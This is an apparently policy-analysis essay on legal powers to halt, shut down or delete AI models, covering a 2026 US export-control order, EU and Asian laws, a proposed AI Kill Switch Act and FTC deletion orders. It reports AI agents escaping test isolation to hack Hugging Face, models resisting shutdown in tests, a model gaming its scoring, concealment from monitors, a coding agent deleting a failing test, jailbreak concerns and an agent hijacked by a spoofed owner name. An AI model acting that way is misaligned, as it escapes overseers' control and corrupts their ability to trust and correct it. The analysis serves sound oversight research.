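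The government's best response is to point to distillation. A foreign lab that collects enough of Fable's answers can train its own model to imitate Fable, so access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The analogy is good, but a court might want to know how much easier distillation is than recovering source code. Anthropic has also weakened its own position by often warning that Chinese labs copy its models this way.

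In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. Its supporters apparently thought BIS lacked this power. Courts tend to give unenacted bills little weight, so BIS's own opinions are probably stronger evidence against the agency. A few days after the order, Rozenshtein found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use is an export.

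### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority and that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some sanctions.

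Export control decisions are generally harder to challenge in court than other federal agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can usually strike down a decision because the agency explained it badly or ignored the evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from that kind of review. A challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so showing that the evidence of a jailbreak was weak might not have been enough to overturn the order.

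Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and each instance is too brief to litigate. The order lasted 18 days, which is brief, but Legion would also have had to show that it could reasonably expect to face another one. No court decided whether access to a model is an export, and the government can argue again that it is.

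The order has also affected companies that never received a letter. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Perez traces the government's leverage in that case to voluntary testing agreements, but the request was also difficult to refuse because the agency making it had just removed a competitor's product. President Trump's June 2 executive order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that his office had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the executive order's voluntary review process.

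### The European Union's withdrawal powers

The EU's AI Act includes withdrawal powers, with separate procedures for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them.

Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

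An order under Article 93 would apply only to the EU market, so the provider could still run the model elsewhere. A company can block a region much more easily than it can sort users by nationality, so such an order need not cause a global shutdown like Anthropic's.

The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so its power to take products off the market is poorly suited to stopping experiments. This is a serious gap, because some of the most alarming incidents happen during tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

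National authorities handle individual AI systems under Articles 79 to 83. Suppose Pellworth used its model to build a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act treats as high-risk. Suppose also that a French hospital found that the tool misjudged heart attacks. If the tool broke the Act's rules, the French authority would have to require Pellworth under Article 79 to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If Pellworth did nothing, the authority would have to act itself. If the Commission found the French measure justified, every other EU country would then have to restrict the tool too.

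The authority could act even if Pellworth had followed every rule, because Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 83 covers paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation, and can also lead to a recall if the company does not fix the problem.

A "recall" can include disabling a system that customers already use, so these powers extend beyond new sales. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press it.

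### Halt powers in Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea, Vietnam and China have also passed laws that let officials stop an AI system or service. The table compares their powers with those of the United States and the EU.

| Law | Who can act | When | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | A license for any foreign access |
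| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When it considers the measure necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities | A risky system, or persistent formal breaches | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown |
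| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | An end to the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies | A serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Several regulators | Serious violations, or refusal to correct them | Suspension of the service |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Several regulators | Security problems or violations, with a full stop if the provider refuses to correct them | Suspension of sign-ups or the service, or a full stop |

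Korea's emergency shutdown is the closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch, because officials can use it before anyone is hurt and without finding that the company broke a rule. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But any central agency can make the request to a developer, provider or user, and no single body is in charge. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency. The newer Korean AI act does not solve the problem, since the minister can act only after an investigation finds a violation.

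Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension without first giving the company a chance to act. Systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026 have at least a year to comply, but the authorities can ask for one to stop sooner if they find it risks serious harm.

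China's rules are mainly about controlling information and services. Under the 2023 rules, regulators normally issue warnings, public criticism and orders to make corrections before suspending a service. The 2026 rules, which cover AI that imitates human interaction, put more responsibility on providers, who must limit or stop their service and keep the relevant records if they discover a major security threat.

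Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and corporate policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Six are the EU's AI Act and the Asian laws in the table. The seventh, from California, requires an AI company to revoke the license of any customer who disables the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Of the binding provisions, only Article 93 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models themselves.

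The share depends partly on how one counts the laws. Thirteen similar US state laws on companion chatbots make up almost a third of the sample, and none of them requires a stop. Perez also left out general laws that can apply to AI, and the June directive relied on one of those. Governments therefore have more power to stop models than one would infer from seven out of forty, but much of it comes from laws written for other purposes. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Homeland Security secretary a dedicated power to stop them.

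### What a sound emergency order needs

Other industries have more experience with emergency orders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Investigators had not yet established the cause. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. China and the EU had already grounded the plane.

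A regulator can act before it knows exactly what went wrong, but it needs evidence about the particular thing it is stopping. Two crashes of the same new aircraft model were strong evidence about that model. A court blocked the Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium because the government lacked such evidence about the other rigs.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable order had the opposite defect, because the government removed one company's models and left others on sale that could do the same things. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had evaluated all models against the same standard. An agency that acts against a single company should be able to answer that question on the day it acts, especially when the company is already in a legal dispute with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon.

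AI regulators can't always wait for a disaster before ordering a halt, so they may have to act on weaker evidence at first, but only for a short halt. Halts also do harm. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71% and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Withdrawing Mythos deprived people, including some in allied countries, of a tool they were using to find and repair security flaws.

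The moratorium also shows that a company can win in court and still gain little. The government replaced the blocked order with a similar one, and the judge held the government in contempt. An appeals court reversed the contempt finding because the injunction covered only the original order. Judicial review is more useful if an agency cannot reissue an order without new evidence or better reasons.

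The Fable order had even fewer checks. It applied "until further notice", and the company did not get the reasons in writing. Under a better procedure, the developer would get a written explanation, with any classified details going to cleared staff, and the order would expire after a few weeks unless an official outside the issuing office renewed it. The Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit on emergency orders is a useful precedent.

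A company also needs to know how it can return its product to use. In November 2020 the FAA published the software changes and other repairs that each 737 MAX needed before flying again, and airlines had to train their pilots on them. The FAA had not set a date for the plane's return or made it wait for the accident investigations to finish. The six-month drilling moratorium, by contrast, was set to end on a fixed date whether or not the rigs had become any safer.

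Anthropic's models returned through something like the FAA's process. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested it, and access returned in stages. But Anthropic and the government worked this out in private after the order, and no one had told the company in advance what would be enough to restore access. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, a condition Anthropic could do nothing to meet.

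Regulators would benefit from an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. A regulator could use these scores to decide when to act and what conditions to set for a model's return, but it should not leave the scale entirely to companies whose products it may have to withdraw.

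## Legal duties to build a kill switch

Anthropic could obey the June 2026 directive within hours because it was able to cut its users' connections to Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department claimed the authority to stop the models but had no switch of its own, so it depended on Anthropic to cut access.

Legislators have mostly started by requiring companies to build and maintain a way to stop their systems. That ability does not always come with the legal authority to order a shutdown. An engineer may be able to shut a model down in seconds even if no official has the power to make her do it. Even a judge with full power over a developer may be unable to stop a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers.

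### Three definitions of a shutdown

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, its training and every derivative under the developer's control. If the bill had applied to Pellworth, it would have covered the chatbot, the successor in training and the compressed version for phones, but not the version the bank runs itself.

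A developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would use the switch and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez notes that in some circumstances, operators of computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

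Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three texts to have become law. It covers high-risk systems, such as Pellworth's tool for ranking emergency patients. The person overseeing the tool must be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Pellworth, as the provider, must build the button and explain it in the instructions. The hospital chooses who may press it. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must also suspend the tool if it has reason to think the tool is risky even when staff follow the instructions.

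The Act does not define a "safe state". If a tool that ranks patients went blank, nurses would lose the list of who was waiting, so a safe halt would presumably leave the list on the screen and let nurses rank the patients themselves.

The duty can also fall on a company that doesn't run the model. Suppose a medical software firm puts its own name on Pellworth's tool. Under Article 25, that firm becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties, although the model still runs on Pellworth's servers. Pellworth has to cooperate with the firm, but mainly to help it get the tool certified.

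The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Perez describes it as the first US proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear whether a shutdown would include training runs and derivatives, as it would have under SB 1047.

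### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If those prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied to its system.

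A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar
- it earned at least $500 million from the system, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

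The revenue condition would leave out a start-up in its first year of sales, however capable its model. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably not be covered either, because it hosts nothing. But the bill could cover a software firm that builds a very successful product on someone else's model, even though the firm cannot switch off that model for anyone outside its product. CISA could fix some of these problems, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, taking into account how developers release their weights.

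### The required capabilities and the triggering incidents

Under rules due within the same 90 days, a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use can avoid a full shutdown. For example, if attackers were sending Pellworth's chatbot one type of prompt, Pellworth could block that type and keep serving everyone else.

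CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, so companies might have to build the switch about three months before the standards were published.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

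- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

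The last item is very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarizes it as a risky action the developer did not intend, but the bill does not require the action to be risky. The item might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test when its developer wanted it to fix the bug. Companies would have to report every incident within 15 days of learning of it, and CISA could receive far more reports than it could usefully read.

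The exclusion for testing may matter even more. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face hack and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, but it does not fit either very well. The hack began inside an internal test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test was still running. The sponsors' draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the hack, which may explain the poor fit.

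In the Fable case, officials feared what users might do with a jailbreak. Nobody had died, and no one had reported that the model was out of control. The secretary could not have issued an order based on a prediction alone.

Perez criticizes the bill for responding to completed incidents when it should also cover imminent harm. This criticism is only partly fair, because incidents such as a model concealing something or interfering with a shutdown may occur long before anyone is hurt. It is much stronger for misuse by people. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the secretary might have to wait until after the attack to act.

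### Carrying out an order and appealing it

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of how it ran), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and the company restart it later.

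CISA would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, but only after an order. The bill does not require companies to practice a shutdown beforehand, and an untested switch may fail when needed.

If the secretary issued a shutdown order for Pellworth's model at noon on a Monday, Pellworth would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The order would stay in force in the meantime. If Pellworth used the full 48 hours, the secretary would have until the following Monday to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. Pellworth could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

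The bill gives customers no appeal, so a firm like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June directive, would need another legal route. Perez also notes that the order has no time limit and that the bill sets no conditions for resuming service, so a company could fix the fault and still have no right to restart.

After notice and a hearing, a company could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. Minor violations corrected within 30 days would not count. The higher penalty would ruin many companies but perhaps not the largest. A company whose model earned $30 billion a year would take in about $82 million a day from it, so the company could pay the fine and still profit from defying the order. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that ignored a resulting injunction would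 risk contempt.

### The bill's prospects

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. By October 19, it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and the House had held no roll call votes on it, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

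Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Otherwise it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which lets him help set the agenda of the new Democratic House. Passing the bill may be harder in the Senate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning his own kill switch bill, but senators said that none of the AI bills before them was advancing.

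Supporters say the bill would help the industry as well as restrain it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares a shutdown capability to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work.

### Why one switch does not stop an agent

An AI agent is a model connected to a program that can act on its outputs. When a user asks an agent to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the message. Someone can therefore stop the agent by taking away the program's passwords, whatever the model produces. This matters because some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, though Perez cautions that the tests show only that this can happen, not that it is common.

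Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene. Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses an agent built on Pellworth's model. After a supplier recalls one batch of anesthetic, the agent has to cancel the affected appointments, text the patients, and order and pay for a replacement. It misreads the notice and treats every batch as recalled. By the time a receptionist notices, the agent has texted 600 patients, queued another 900 cancellations, ordered a year's supply and scheduled the payment for midnight. The table shows what would happen if someone intervened at only one of the six places.

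| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Pellworth | New instructions from the model | The program works through the 900 cancellations |
| Connections to tools and services | The clinics | Changes to the booking system, if they cut that connection | Texts and orders, which use other connections |
| The server running the program | The clinics or a cloud company | The program, unless it restarts on another server | The midnight payment, which the bank already has |
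| The servers running the model | Pellworth | Answers to every customer who relies on those servers | The 900 cancellations |
| The chips in those servers | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips allow it | The model on those chips | The program, which runs on other machines |
| The power supply | A utility or data center | Everything in the building | The order, the payment and anything running elsewhere |

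None of these steps takes back the 600 texts. The clinics would do best to revoke all of the program's passwords at once, copy its logs, shut down its server, and then call the supplier and the bank before midnight. The order matters because cutting the power first could destroy the records that show which patients need an apology and a new appointment.

No AI law in Perez's survey covers servers, chips or the power supply. H.R. 9917 deals mainly with Pellworth's part of the system and would not require the clinics to do anything. Perez proposes an emergency power to give orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. The orders would have to specify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users. The clinics would benefit more from his proposal to require a delay before certain actions become final, so that a payment waits before it settles and a deleted file stays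 recoverable.

Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. Regulators would not have to find every machine in an emergency, because the chips would stop by default. But a mistaken refusal to renew would also stop every lawful use of those chips.

Any kill switch also has to verify who is using it. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him administrative control. A competitor or hostile government could use a poorly secured kill switch to do similar damage.

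### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

A duty to build kill switches helps only if the lack of a switch is the problem. Perez's study of AI incidents offers some evidence on this. He found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 cases (about 80%) and also examined whether one had been possible. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex judged each case separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance and his own review.

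A switch only helps if people use it, and in 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

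In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible but either the legal authority or the technology was missing:

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that were legal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

In a typical legal gap, a platform could have removed a deepfake but nobody could make it do so. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of a technical gap, because the car's cameras did not distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. Technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agents. Those 30 cases seem to support a duty to build switches, but a law about the largest AI models would not cover most of them, because 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

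The figures are less reliable than they appear. The two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm and in 80% on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed their answers in five.

The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. There are good reasons for the rule, but someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms cannot reliably detect such content would classify these cases as technical gaps. If all 249 were counted that way, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

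The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. If a company stops a model before it hurts anyone, the case may never appear, so 80% is not the failure rate for AI systems in general. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, and only about a tenth involve agents, so the study is much better evidence about deepfakes and scams than about the systems that worry the sponsors of kill switch bills.

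### What developers can already do

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt model output on its research machines within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. The decision itself may take much longer, because the company first has to know that the problem is its own. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until four days later, so a fast switch would not have helped during that time.

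Other companies have also stopped or reversed work on their models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was gaming its scoring. The company had also frozen some of its training environments in April. It had not told the public about either step at the time.

A pause announced by a company may not stop all work on a model. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

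Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (whose framework dates from April 2025) and found that none commits the company to maintaining a way to stop a model that is already running. The frameworks mostly cover whether to continue developing a model or release it. A developer may be able to do more than its framework promises, but a legal duty would still be useful because a company can abandon a voluntary system without telling anyone.

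### When a shutdown does harm

A sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Cutting power to a chemical plant during a reaction may cause the explosion or leak that operators were trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a planned sequence. US workplace safety law allows for a planned shutdown even when a court orders a dangerous operation to stop.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to the risk for businesses that depend on AI models, which are increasingly part of other services. If Pellworth shut down its model, the bank and the dental clinics would face very different problems from a hospital that used it to rank emergency patients.

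H.R. 9917 only partly addresses the risk to critical infrastructure. CISA would have to consider that risk when writing its rules, but the bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh it before ordering a shutdown. The order only has to be proportionate to the incident. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring the secretary to consider who depends on the model and whether a narrower order would be enough.

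Moving customers to an earlier version, one of the measures in the bill, would often be the easiest solution, but it works only if that version does not have the same fault and the company has kept it ready to run. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without AI, which existing rules on emergency planning do not require. The hospital would have to keep enough nurses who can rank patients by hand and have them practice regularly.

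## Model deletion ordered by regulators

Between 2019 and 2024, the FTC required at least eight companies to destroy any models or algorithms they had built from certain data, usually because they had gathered the data by deceiving people or without a parent's consent. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead make a company preserve the weights of any model it had to shut down.

### Why deleting the data was not enough

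*Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2024) describes the FTC's older practice, in which a company that misused personal data had to delete the data and perhaps pay a fine but could keep whatever it had built. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* gives settlements with Facebook and YouTube as examples.

Under that approach, Pellworth could comply by erasing the patients' messages, and its trained chatbot would still work without them. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) quotes this line as the premise of the remedy.

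Supporters also expect deletion to deter companies that can easily afford a fine. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who now runs the Signal Foundation, argued that "the data and the models are where the money is." Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected the threat of deletion to encourage good record-keeping as well, because a company that cannot show which data went into which model may have to delete more of its models.

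The argument about profit is strongest when a model's abilities come mostly from the unlawful data, as with a face-recognition model trained on one app's photos. It is weaker for Pellworth, because the forum's messages are a tiny part of its training data and losing the model would cost it far more than it gained by copying them.

### The FTC's orders from 2019 to 2024

Cambridge Analytica wanted to help political campaigns target American voters by personality. Commissioner Noah Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that in 2014 the company worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher, on a Facebook app that offered people a few dollars to take a survey and share their profile data. Half of the first participants refused to share the data. The app then promised not to download users' names or any other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook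 IDs anyway.

Kogan used the survey answers and Facebook "likes" of at least 250,000 people to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score their friends, at least 50 million people who had never answered the survey.

The FTC's *Final Order*, issued on November 25, 2019, gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to destroy the Facebook data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from it "in whole or in part". The company could wait to destroy copies held by government agencies, such as the UK's data protection regulator, until the agencies returned them. Aleksandr Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted similar terms in settlements.

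The next order was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused the company of breaking its promises to use face recognition only on the photos of people who opted in and to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information.

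The order was stricter about the models than about the data. Everalbum also had to destroy its face embeddings, the lists of numbers it had computed to represent individual faces, except those of users who consented before the deadline. It had to destroy the models even if every user consented.

The FTC used versions of this wording in six more cases, most of which the law firm Locke Lord has summarized.

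| Case | What the FTC alleged | Models and algorithms to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | A diet app collected children's data without properly telling parents or getting their consent | Any developed with the children's data |
| Ring (2023) | A camera company let staff and contractors watch customers' videos, and its poor security let hackers in | Any derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed |
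| Edmodo (2023) | An education platform collected children's data without valid consent | Any developed with data that neither a parent nor a school had authorized it to collect |
| Rite Aid (2024) | A pharmacy chain used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as suspected criminals | Any derived from the photos and videos used or collected in running the system |
| X-Mode (2024) | A data broker improperly collected people's location data | Any developed with that data |
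| Avast (2024) | A security software company improperly collected and sold browsing data | Any derived from that data |

WW and Edmodo, like Everalbum, had 90 days to destroy their models, while Rite Aid had 45. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advised companies to plan for operating without an important model, since they might not have time to build another.

It is hard to tell how much these orders cost the companies. Cambridge Analytica and Rite Aid were in bankruptcy. The court suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty because the company could not pay. The order against WW may not have destroyed any models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained a model on the children's data, and the settlement did not identify one.

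The Everalbum case provides better evidence of deletion, because the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. But it had already released a newer face-recognition model, which it said used no photos from the Ever app. The FTC has not yet made a thriving company give up its main product, though the remedy may frighten companies.

None of these orders reached a large general-purpose model. One reason is that the FTC's easiest cases involve broken promises, and developers train such models largely on text from people they promised nothing. Pellworth never told the forum's patients that it would leave their messages alone. Unless Pellworth misled someone else, the FTC would have to prove that copying the messages was "unfair". To do that, it would have to show that the copying caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that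 consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Locke Lord notes that unfairness is harder to prove than deception.

### The FTC's change of course in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FTC finalized an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products it had developed from that data. President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March, and a Republican resigned in November. That left two of the five seats filled, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

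In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. The order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. Such a requirement would make a case against Pellworth even harder.

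The change also shows in settlements. Disney paid $10 million to settle a children's privacy case but did not have to delete any data. On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas that only required the companies to stop misrepresenting how they handled data, not to delete anything or pay.

The OkCupid case was a lot like Everalbum's. In 2014, contrary to its privacy policy, OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which one of OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai trained face-recognition models on the photos. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid could not delete models it didn't own. But the FTC could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the models, as it had required Rite Aid to tell the companies that received its data.

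Clarifai deleted the photos and the models anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, and later told the office of Representative Lori Trahan. A company can thus delete models without an order, perhaps because keeping them has become embarrassing. Clarifai had held the photos for almost twelve years before deleting them.

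On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) took this as a sign that the FTC might abandon the remedy. But Meador also said that every option remained available and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem." Deletion could sometimes meet that test better than the alternatives, since a promise of more honest privacy policies did little for the OkCupid users whose faces had trained Clarifai's models.

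### The FTC's authority to order deletion

The FTC Act does not mention deleting models. Section 5 lets the agency order a company to "cease and desist" from unfair or deceptive practices, and section 13(b) lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. The FTC used its own administrative process against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, and sued Rite Aid in federal court.

Slaughter traced the remedy to the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. The Supreme Court has long allowed the FTC to order "fencing-in relief," which forbids more than the exact practice a company used so that the company cannot switch to a slightly different one. Phillips cited the Court's fencing-in decisions in the Cambridge Analytica opinion, but he described the deletion clause in one sentence and did not explain why a power to prevent future violations includes a power to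 destroy an algorithm.

Sokler and colleagues call the case a settlement, but the FTC decided it after the bankrupt company failed to respond to the complaint. Its bankruptcy trustee did not object. All the other cases in the table were settlements, as was Everalbum's, so the FTC has never had to defend a deletion order against a company that contested it.

Judges signed some of the orders, including those against WW and Rite Aid, but their approval doesn't show that a court would have ordered deletion after a trial. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a consent decree can give a plaintiff more than a court could have awarded after a trial. A judge who approves a settlement mainly checks that it is fair, lawful and related to the dispute. Companies that settle also give up their right to appeal, as Everalbum did. Gesser and colleagues therefore expected the FTC to keep seeking deletion until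 a court ruled that it had gone too far, which no court has yet done.

A company that contested an FTC deletion order in court would rely on *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion for deceiving borrowers. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency obtain such payments, because the section authorizes injunctions, which address ongoing or future conduct, and the payment was for past conduct.

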